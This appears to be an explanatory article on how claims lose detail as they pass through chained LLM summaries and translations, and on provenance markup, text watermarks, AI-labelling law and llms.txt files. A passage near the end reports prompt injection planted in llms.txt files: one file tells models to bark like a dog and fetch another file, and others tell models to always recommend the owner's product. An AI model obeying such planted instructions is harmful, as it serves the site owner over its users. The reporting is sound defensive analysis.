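Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. Jang and colleagues found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words in machine learning abstracts before ChatGPT's release to 1.45 afterwards, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. The timing fits the idea that language models remove cautious wording when researchers use them to write, but other changes in the field could have contributed.

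### How details disappear along a chain

An abstract is already a summary, so a chatbot's answer based on one is two steps away from the full results. A blog post based on that answer is three steps away. The simplest way to estimate the damage is to assume that each step loses a given detail with the same probability, *e*. The detail then survives *k* steps with probability:

(1 − e)ᵏ

| Loss per step | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
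|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

Readers often need several details at once to interpret a finding properly. For the valve finding, they need the number of valves, the test method and the restriction to one batch. If each step has an independent 5% chance of losing each detail, all three remain after five steps only 46% of the time.

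The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that a lost detail never comes back. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides data for checking the first assumption. In its experiments, small models with seven to nine billion parameters translated English texts into other languages and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell onto a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which was followed by an explosion.

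Another program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured the share of claims in each new version that the original supported. In chains that passed through both French and Thai, with two models taking turns at random, that share was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. This is equivalent to a constant loss of about 24% of the remaining share per round over the first ten rounds, and about 0.5% per round over the next 90.

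The formula fails badly over long chains. The most fragile claims are probably lost first, leaving very general ones that are hard to get wrong, such as that there was an accident. The measure also differs slightly from the formula's because it covers only the claims present in the new text, so a version that omitted half of the original and changed nothing else would still get a perfect score.

The language made a large difference. Chains through French, German or Dutch lost little, while chains through Thai lost the most, possibly because the models had seen less Thai in training. When Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase 30 articles in English instead, factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

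People distort messages too. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) asked crowd workers to shorten 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters. The first worker in a chain cut the text to 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64. Other workers shortened the original abstract directly to each length. Comparing the two groups shows how much distortion comes from passing a message along rather than from shortening it.

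Repeated summarizing did the most damage to the study's conclusions. Chains of summaries preserved them intact over 15 percentage points less often than direct summaries did. In one abstract, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking. That qualification became less clear as the text got shorter, and the final version in one chain contradicted the paper.

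Here, too, the loss per step changed as a chain went on, with key phrases becoming more likely to survive another step and facts less likely. A phrase can remain after the fact it belonged to is lost. In the lorry story, the number 50,000 was first the value of a car and ended up as a compensation payment. A program that checks a summary only for matching names and numbers would miss this kind of error.

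An extra summarizing step can occasionally help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries based on the best version from the previous step preserved most types of fact at least as well as summaries made directly from the abstract. A clear 500-character text is easier to shorten than a technical one four times as long. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the general description of the treatment, which were still preserved less well. Keeping the original wording also seemed to help in the later steps.

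The human and machine results cannot show which is the better messenger, because the people were shortening texts and the models were translating them.

### What low temperature and strict prompts change

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the French chain with Llama at five temperatures. At a temperature close to 0, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At 1.0, it kept falling. This is probably because a model at a very low temperature almost always chooses the most probable next word. Once a round trip through French returns exactly the text that went in, every later round will return the same text, including any mistakes from the first two rounds.

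A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, also preserved more of the original. This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that a request for accuracy backfired. The tasks may account for the difference, because a summarizer, unlike a translator, has to leave out some details, and "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which. An instruction to state the number of valves and the batch might be more useful for a summary of the valve report, though neither study tested instructions of that kind.

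### Why some errors converge

The survival formula counts each error as a loss. Many errors also change the text in a consistent direction, and when these errors repeat, different texts become more alike.

The results for ChatGPT-4o show how this could happen. Given the plain request, it produced generalized summaries of 48 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts and restricted summaries of 3 of the 20 generalized ones. If each step in a chain of summaries kept these rates, generalizing 60% of restricted texts and restricting 15% of generalized ones, the generalized share would settle at 80% whatever it was at the start. From 20%, it would rise to 65%, then 76%, then 79%. From 88%, the share in the broader journals, it would fall to 82% after one step.

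At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates, the share would settle at about 54%. These are extrapolations from a single step and depend heavily on the few abstracts that went from generalized to restricted.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, which rephrased them, took inspiration from them or continued them over 50 steps. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

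They call the value a chain moves towards its *attractor*. To find it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a chain's final value from its starting value. If the line has intercept *I* and a slope *s* between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach *I*/(1 − *s*). A slope near 0 means a strong attractor, because the starting text then has little influence on the result. The ChatGPT-4o example has the same form, with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of 0.6 for each step, which gives an attractor of 0.8.

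Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. The attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so tighter instructions again limited the change.

The experiment did not measure accuracy, and a text can become more cheerful without becoming less true. It does suggest that texts from unrelated sources may become similar in tone and difficulty after passing through the same model. Their resemblance is therefore poor evidence that they share a source, and no evidence that they confirm each other. The models were not trained further during the experiment, so this effect is separate from the degradation that can occur when developers train new models on old models' output.

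### Bixonimania, a disease with convincing papers

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out false medical information. Its supposed cause was blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

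The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was helping users work out whether they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that asked about symptoms without naming the condition. In this first step, the chatbots repeated the claim but left out every detail that would have exposed it as false.

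It is not clear how the claim reached the chatbots. aicentral attributes the answers to training data, but Copilot can also search the web, so an answer that appeared within months of the preprints could have come from either.

The claim then returned to the scientific literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks researchers who make this mistake are using AI tools to compile references without reading them. The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. Futurism quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references", one of them to a fictitious disease.

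Even then, the correction did not spread reliably. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days later described it as real.

Commentary on the hoax introduced new errors. A viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. But aicentral wrongly attributes the citations of the preprints to the journal's peer reviewers rather than to the paper's authors.

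Reading either preprint would have been enough to catch the hoax, but checking that the reference existed would not have exposed it, because both preprints were online. That check does catch fabricated references, which are becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University that found them in one in 277 PubMed-indexed papers from 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023.

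Bixonimania is also a difficult case for any system that prefers primary records. The two preprints were based on no patients or observations, so they were a primary record only of what the team had written. But they had authors, an institution, funding and the usual structure of a scientific paper. A program that sorts documents by form would have classed them as original research and given them more weight than a news story. Tracing every chatbot answer to its source would have led to the same two preprints.

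A pipeline could look for signs that the underlying work took place. A search of a register of institutions would have shown that the lead author's university did not exist. No other research group had described the condition either. The lack of other reports would not by itself justify rejecting a paper, because every real discovery starts with one report, but it is a good reason not to present the condition to patients as established.

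### Vegetative electron microscopy, a phrase from a scanning error

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose by accident, yet it has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri investigated its origin for The Conversation in 2025.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has been traced to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in columns. When someone digitized the pages, the software read across the columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy." Decades later the phrase appeared in English in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a separate translation mistake. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

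The investigators then gave language models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues thought Common Crawl was the most likely source, but they could not confirm this because the companies do not publish their training data.

The original articles were sound primary records, and the error entered when a program extracted their text. Comparing that text with an image of the page would have caught it, as would a test for lines that stop making sense at the gap between columns. For the later papers, an editor could have asked the authors which instrument they had used. Counting sources would have given the wrong answer, because two apparently independent errors, one in scanning and one in translation, produced the same phrase.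 Independent errors rarely coincide like this, but these two were similar and both led to a familiar technical term.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia derived from another

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its Grok model. Many of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two sites in *What did Elon change?* and found that much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, including articles without the notice. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

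Other companies' chatbots soon began to use Grokipedia. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, some of them about Iranian institutions.

An answer may cite both encyclopedias for a fact that comes from a single source. Wikipedia took the fact from a newspaper or a book, and Grok may have taken it from Wikipedia. The adaptation notice would reveal this for some articles. For the rest, a program could compare the wording with older versions of the Wikipedia article, because the public page histories show which text came first.

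A close match would justify counting the two articles once, but a sentence that appears only in Grokipedia would still need checking. Grok may have taken it from a good source, taken it from a bad one or made it up, and the only way to find out is to look for the claim in the source it cites.

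## Markup that states where a text came from

*Provenance markup* states where a text came from in a fixed, machine-readable form, either attached to the text or embedded in it. Without it, a program has to find and interpret a sentence written for people, such as the notice on some Grokipedia articles that they are adapted from Wikipedia.

Publishers can use markup to name a text's sources, to disclose that a model wrote it, or to sign it so that readers can detect later changes. Most schemes do only one or two of these. In the invented valve case, a reader could still count the report many times even if every machine-written page had an "AI-generated" label, because the label doesn't show that the pages share a source.

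### Naming the source

*PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) turns W3C's provenance model into terms that a web page can use. W3C made it a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard, on 30 April 2013. The most general term, `wasDerivedFrom`, links a text to whatever it came from. Narrower kinds of derivation include `wasQuotedFrom` and `hadPrimarySource`, so a program that finds either one can infer `wasDerivedFrom`.

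There is no specific term for summaries, but a publisher can attach a "Derivation" record to a link, which W3C describes as a place for additional information about the link. If a valve page links to a report, for example, the record could show that a model produced the page by summarizing the report.

Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read, offers two simpler properties. `isBasedOn` identifies a work the page is derived from, and `citation` identifies any work it refers to. The valve page's author linked to the report but read only a news story, so accurate markup would list the story under `isBasedOn` and the report under `citation`. Listing the report under `isBasedOn` instead would hide the page's reliance on the news story, which could have introduced errors.

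### Disclosing machine authorship

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organizations, maintains a list of codes for the origin of digital media. A photograph from a digital camera has one code, and the output of a generative model has another, `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. The list also has codes for minor human edits and for composites with generated parts, but none for a summary of another document.

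Schema.org's `digitalSourceType` property lets a web page carry an IPTC code. In August 2026, it appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains in Google's index, according to schema.org's page *digitalSourceType*.

A single label for a whole page cannot show that a person wrote the article and a model wrote the sidebar. Weekly (2026) therefore proposed an `ai-disclosure` attribute for any HTML element, with the values `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`. An example in TechWyse's *Why the Proposal to Label AI-Generated Content in HTML* also includes the names of the model and its provider. A W3C community group began public meetings on the subject in May 2026, but according to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* page, such groups do not necessarily represent the views of W3C's members.

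*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2025) proposed putting the disclosure in an HTTP header, a line that a server sends with a page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the HTTP standard, has not adopted the proposal, and the attribute is not a standard either. The IETF's status page for the draft, also titled *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), lists it as expired. Abaris (2026) is another revision, dated 30 January, but such drafts expire after six months unless renewed.

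### Signing a text with C2PA

Anyone can type these statements into a page, and anyone who copies the page can change them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) addresses the second problem with digital signatures. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes a signed package called a manifest.

To make a C2PA manifest, a publisher's software records statements about the text, called assertions. One of these must record whether the software created the text or opened existing text, and it can include the IPTC code for generated content. The software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. It combines the hash and the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A reader's program can recalculate the hash and use the signer's public certificate to check the signature.

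A manifest can also name sources, which C2PA calls ingredients. An ingredient can be the earlier version of an edited file, a component of a larger work, or an input to a generative model. If a model used the report to write a valve page, the publisher could list the report as an input.

C2PA's founders had mainly photographs and videos in mind, and text is harder to sign because it is often shared without a file. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports the three methods in version 2.4 of the specification. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers don't display. Source code and similar files can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the software converts the manifest to invisible characters and adds them at the end.

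These characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, one for each possible byte. A manifest of 10,000 bytes therefore becomes 10,000 invisible characters, which take up about 39,000 bytes in the usual web encoding, far more than the text of a short article.

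The specification recommends the plain-text method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) objected that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, but accepted that it is unlikely to interfere with search or text display. Their paper opened a discussion in Unicode's technical committee and made no recommendation.

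### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it adds nothing to the text. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a random number normally determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking system instead derives the random number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the words fit the pattern. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

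A simplified version shows how the pattern arises. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to "overcast" and "grey" as the next word in a sentence about the weather. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by coin toss. The program then draws twice from the model's probabilities and keeps the draw with the higher number, breaking ties at random.

Across many sentences, each word still appears half the time. The two draws produce different words half the time, and when they do, at least one of the words has a 1 in three cases out of four. The chosen word therefore has a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 62.5%, compared with 50% in text written without the key. Over 200 such choices, marked text averages 125 ones instead of 100. Unmarked text would reach 125 about once in 4,000 times.

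The signal weakens quickly when the model has little choice of words. If only a quarter of the words offer a free choice and the detector can't tell which, it needs 16 times as many words for the same confidence, or 3,200 instead of 200. SynthID-Text repeats the contest several times for each word, which strengthens the signal but can't create a choice where only one word is right. Anthropic says the watermark is sparser in factual passages. A valve summary full of batch numbers and test results would be harder to detect than an essay of the same length.

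According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it tested the method on live Gemini traffic, though critics argue that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, as saying that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

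By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, which Anthropic applies worldwide. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the temperature from its default. Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that lowering the temperature makes summaries more faithful, but a user who does so with one of these models may lose the watermark.

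OpenAI's approach is narrower. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company will watermark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while developers who use its models through the API can opt in. Sites that generate pages automatically probably use the API, so many of their pages may remain unmarked. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

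Testing for a company's watermark requires that company's key. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, as well as some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A rival screening billions of pages for training would need permission from each provider. Even then, a positive result would show only that the provider's model was probably involved, not which document it had summarized.

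### Marking up a valve page

The following invented page, credited to an invented model, uses most of these schemes. It encodes its statements about where the text came from in RDFa, a W3C standard for adding data to HTML.

```html
<head>
  <link rel="c2pa-manifest" href="/valves.c2pa">
</head>
<body>
  <article resource="/valves" typeof="schema:Article"
           ai-disclosure="ai-generated" ai-model="ExampleModel 2">
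    <span property="schema:digitalSourceType"
          resource="schema:TrainedAlgorithmicMediaDigitalSource"></span>
    <p>
      <span property="prov:wasAttributedTo" resource="#model"
            typeof="prov:SoftwareAgent">ExampleModel 2</span>
      wrote this page from the
      <a property="schema:isBasedOn prov:hadPrimarySource"
         href="/valve-report">investigators' report</a>.
    </p>
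    <p>The investigators tested twelve valves from one batch...</p>
  </article>
</body>
```

The link in the head leads to a signed C2PA manifest, which would list the report as an input. The attributes on the article and the empty `span` with the IPTC code both mark the article as written by a model. In the first paragraph, `wasAttributedTo` names the generator, while `isBasedOn` and `hadPrimarySource` name the report. A human reader sees only a sentence with a link.

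Common Crawl stores the page in more than one form. As Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* explains, its WARC files contain the full HTML, while its WET files contain only the body text. A pipeline that starts from the WET file receives this:

```
ExampleModel 2 wrote this page from the investigators' report.
The investigators tested twelve valves from one batch...
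```

All the attributes are gone, along with the address behind the words "investigators' report". The text still shows that a model wrote the page from some report, but a program could no longer identify that report. The publisher could have prevented this by putting the report's title, date and reference number in the sentence itself.

The table shows what would probably happen to each kind of statement if the copier pasted the whole article as plain text and the rewriter replaced nearly every word.

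| Statement | WARC file | WET file | Copy and paste | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV and schema.org terms | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| `ai-disclosure` attribute | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| HTTP header | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Link to a C2PA manifest | Link kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| C2PA in invisible characters | Kept | Often kept | Usually kept | Lost |
| Statistical watermark | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Lost |
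| Visible sentence naming the source | Kept | Usually kept | Kept | Depends on the rewriter |

Even when the invisible characters survive, the signature check may fail. The software normalizes accented letters before hashing, but an extraction program may also change line breaks or remove a menu, so that the text no longer matches the hash. Someone who copies only the first paragraph loses the manifest, which is at the end. If another watermarked model rewrites the text, its watermark replaces the old one, so a detector would identify only the most recent model.

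A pipeline can avoid most of this loss by starting from the WARC file, reading the markup before it discards the HTML, and storing the source's address alongside the text. This does not guarantee that a model would learn anything from such a label. Pew also found that only 10% to 15% of pages had even a publication date in their code, so there may be little to store at present.

### What the law requires in December 2026

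Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide generative systems and those that publish the results. Providers must mark their systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable way. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older ones had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, gave older systems the extra four months (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

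Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026), this duty applies only to content without human review or editorial control. An industrial accident is plausibly a matter of public interest, so a site that published a chatbot's valve summary would need to label it unless an editor had checked the summary and taken responsibility for it.

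The duty on providers has exceptions for standard editing and for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The argument that a faithful summary qualifies looks weak, because a summary has new wording and omits most of the original. The law firm Ropes & Gray also warns that the European Commission's guidelines may narrow exceptions that seem to apply. Anthropic says that summaries can carry its mark.

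The Commission's code of practice sets out how to comply. It is voluntary, though Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The duties themselves are compulsory, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

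None of these duties requires anyone to name the document behind a summary. Article 50 also doesn't require companies that collect training data to look for marks or preserve them. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that summary covers the collection as a whole, not the history of each page. According to the law firm Cobalt, content that was in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

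China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that generate text for the public to display a notice in or near the text and to record the provider and a content number in the file metadata. Platforms must check this metadata and tell users when it identifies a post as generated. A notice within the text could survive extraction into a training corpus, but one elsewhere on the page might not, and the file metadata would normally be lost. Like Article 50, the measures don't require a notice to name the source of a summary or require builders of training sets to keep the notice.

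### Objections to relying on markup

Much of this markup is voluntary, and publishers have little reason to add it. Fabien Gandon, a researcher at Inria, asked Weekly what would lead publishers to adopt the attribute apart from EU regulation. A pipeline that discards every page with an AI label could make the problem worse by giving publishers a reason to remove the labels. A pipeline could instead favour pages that name their sources.

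Watermarks partly avoid the problem because the provider, not the publisher, adds them. But people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, and anyone can rewrite a marked text. OpenAI acknowledges that people can strip metadata or lose it when they upload and download files, and responds by combining several signals.

For this reason, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the page. As an invented example, suppose that half of all pages are machine-written, that 40% of those carry a detectable mark, and that a detector wrongly reports a mark on 0.1% of human-written pages. Finding a mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.001, or 400, in favour of machine writing. Finding none has a ratio of 0.6/0.999, or about 0.6, so an unmarked page still has a 38% chance of being machine-written.

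A genuine mark can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with marked press releases. If a court published Claude's translation of a ruling, that text would carry a watermark too, although all its claims came from the judge. The IPTC codes could distinguish a human text with minor machine edits from a generated one only if the publisher chose the right code, and they have no code for a translation.

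Plain markup is easy to forge. Anyone could list the valve report as a page's primary source without having read it. C2PA makes it difficult to alter a signed statement unnoticed, or to sign in someone else's name, but a signer can still lie. A forger can also remove the manifest and attach a new one. To counter this, C2PA keeps copies of manifests in a repository, where anyone can search for a work by its watermark or content fingerprint. In C2PA's example, a forger passes off an old video as recent, and a news producer finds the original manifest with its earlier timestamp. The search should also work for copied text, but a thorough paraphrase would probably match neither the watermark nor the fingerprint.

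Even honest markup does not show that a text is accurate. C2PA's specification *Content Credentials* covers whether provenance data is valid and untampered, not whether it is good or bad. Osmanovic Thunström's team could have put valid signatures on the bixonimania preprints.

`isBasedOn` identifies the sources a page drew on, but it isn't meant to show whether the page is accurate. If the investigators withdrew the invented valve report, a program could use `isBasedOn` to find the pages that depended on it, except where publishers had omitted the property.

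## llms.txt and what it tells models about a site

Provenance markup usually describes a single page, but a website can also publish `llms.txt`, a text file that describes the whole site for language models. The site's owner could use it to separate records from summaries, but the format has no field for who wrote a page or what it was derived from. Website software generates most of these files automatically, so the file itself is often machine-written commentary on the site.

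### The format

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed the llms.txt format in September 2024. Web pages are full of menus, advertisements and code, and most sites are too large to fit in a model's prompt. Developers had to guess which pages to give a model. Howard (2024), in */llms.txt*, argued that "site authors know best" and should list the pages themselves.

The file uses Markdown, which marks headings, lists and links in plain text. Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2*, dated 10 August 2026, requires only a top-level heading with the name of the site or project. A short summary can follow, then paragraphs of background, then lists of links under second-level headings, and each link can have a note after it. In the first version, a program could skip the links under a heading called "Optional" when space was short. According to *Changes* (2026), which explains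 the revision, that heading is now only a convention.

Howard also recommends publishing a Markdown copy of each useful page, usually at the same address with `.md` added. Version 2 adds two link relations, which are labels for how documents are connected. A site can put them in a page's code or in an HTTP header. `rel="alternate"` links a page to its Markdown copy, and `rel="describedby"` links it to the llms.txt file that covers it. An llms.txt file covers the pages under its own path, so `/docs/llms.txt` covers only the documentation.

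These relations are closer to provenance information than anything in the file. A pipeline that finds `alternate` can count the page and its Markdown copy as one document.

Some sites also publish `llms-full.txt`, which the specification does not define. *llms.txt convention* describes it as the site's full content joined into one Markdown document. Deduplication would probably miss this extra copy. On a site with 40 pages of equal length, each page makes up 2.5% of the combined file, far below the 75% similarity that Ai2 looked for in its PDFs.

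Howard expected llms.txt to be useful mainly at inference, when a finished model answers users, and reports that people have used it that way. An agent, a program in which a model carries out a task, reads or searches the file and follows the links it needs. Howard adds that training runs could also use the information.

### Files that set permissions

llms.txt has no effect on access, though its name resembles that of robots.txt, the file in which site owners ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. specification.website's */llms.txt* points out that listing a page does not open it to crawlers and omitting it does not protect it.

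Ordinary robots.txt rules cover which pages a crawler may visit, but not what its operator may do with them afterwards. Several newer schemes try to set rules for that later use.

| Scheme | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | `Disallow: /archives/` | Which pages a crawler may visit |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | Search, input to a model, training |
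| IETF AI preferences | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | Search, input to a model, training |
| Shared training opt-out | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, then `Disallow: /` | Training only |

Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced Content Signals as an addition to robots.txt. It planned to add the line in the table to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had already used its service to opt out of training. But most crawlers ignore such lines, according to specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt*. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found the lines at only 21 of 502 news publishers.

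The IETF's scheme is still a draft. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the categories, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) describes how to attach them to content. If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one normally applies. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt shows only which server it came from. A reader cannot tell whether the writer, the publisher or a hosting company chose it.

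The shared opt-out has more support from AI companies. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to adopt it in late October 2026. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic designed it around an invented crawler name so that publishers can state a preference with existing robots.txt commands. The scheme does not count a rule addressed to all crawlers as a training preference. Sasson (2026) reported on 1 November, in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did not honour it yet.

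None of these schemes records where a text came from, but they could change the proportion of records to commentary in a corpus. If the investigators in the invented valve case opt out of training and the sites with the eighteen derived pages do not, a developer who respects the opt-out will train on the commentary without the report.

### What 584,107 files contain

*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (Common Crawl, 2026) examines what publishers put in llms.txt, using the results of 6,563,125 requests. For that crawl, Common Crawl requested the file from a large random sample of hosts it had recently reached without problems, and llms-full.txt from a smaller sample. It also added hosts that had served either file in the two previous crawls.

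About 70% of the requests for llms.txt found no file, and many of the others returned an ordinary web page. More than a tenth of the successful responses contained robots.txt instead. After discarding empty files, Common Crawl had 584,107 left to analyse.

Among requests for llms.txt alone, 11.7% returned text. This estimate covers hosts that Common Crawl can reach, not the whole web. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) confirmed one of the two files at 9.3% of the top 1,000 domains, but its check was inconclusive for another 47.4%.

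Common Crawl classed 68.3% of the files as template-generated. Some plugins sign their files, and others leave a recognizable structure. To find the rest, it removed the title, summary, links and numbers, then looked for files whose remaining text was identical. The main producers filled in the format very differently.

| Producer | Share of all files | Files with a title and summary | Median number of links |
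|---|---|---|---|
| Wix, a website builder | 41.3% | 94% | 3 |
| All in One SEO, a plugin | 12.5% | 0% | 138 |
| Yoast, a plugin | 6.9% | 82% | 21 |
| GoDaddy, for domains on sale | 2.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Unknown | 33.8% | 64% | 11 |

Of the files, 49.9% had the full structure of a title, a summary and lists of links, while 22.6% had no links. Only 32.9% had a note on any link, although these notes are the easiest place to state who wrote a document and what it was based on.

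Templated files are not necessarily machine-written, because a plugin can copy page titles into a list without a language model. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* describes the files without a template as "human-authored", but its method shows only that they did not match a template, so a chatbot could have written any of them.

Common Crawl found traces of a chatbot in 1.43% of the files. These included unfilled placeholders such as "[Insert company name]", links tagged as coming from ChatGPT, formatting marks left around a whole document and, in 287 files, citation codes that ChatGPT leaves in copied answers. The true share of files written with a chatbot is probably much higher, because anyone who tidies up a chatbot's answer removes these traces.

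Common Crawl interprets the traces as signs that someone asked a chatbot to write the file and published the answer unedited. But in its own breakdown, about 65% of the files with traces came from three WordPress plugins that generate llms.txt automatically. The plugins may have copied the traces from pages that already contained chatbot text, in which case the traces are evidence about those pages, not about who wrote the file.

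Because models read llms.txt as guidance, it is also an obvious place for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to divert a model from its task. Common Crawl searched for the most serious kind, and its staff read all ten candidates. Four were genuine, including one that told the model to bark like a dog and fetch another file. The other six were false alarms, such as an engineer's explanation of how language models work.

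Milder attempts to influence models were more common. Common Crawl found gentle steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files. It found promotional instructions in 102 files, some of which told models to always recommend the owner's product. The true numbers are probably higher, because Common Crawl searched for fixed phrases. A publisher willing to write such instructions might also list an advertisement as an independent report.

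### Who requests the files

Most llms.txt files seem to go unread. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined logs from 137,210 domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a marketing software company. About 28% of the domains published the file, probably a higher share than on the web at large because Ahrefs' customers tend to be technically minded. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests.

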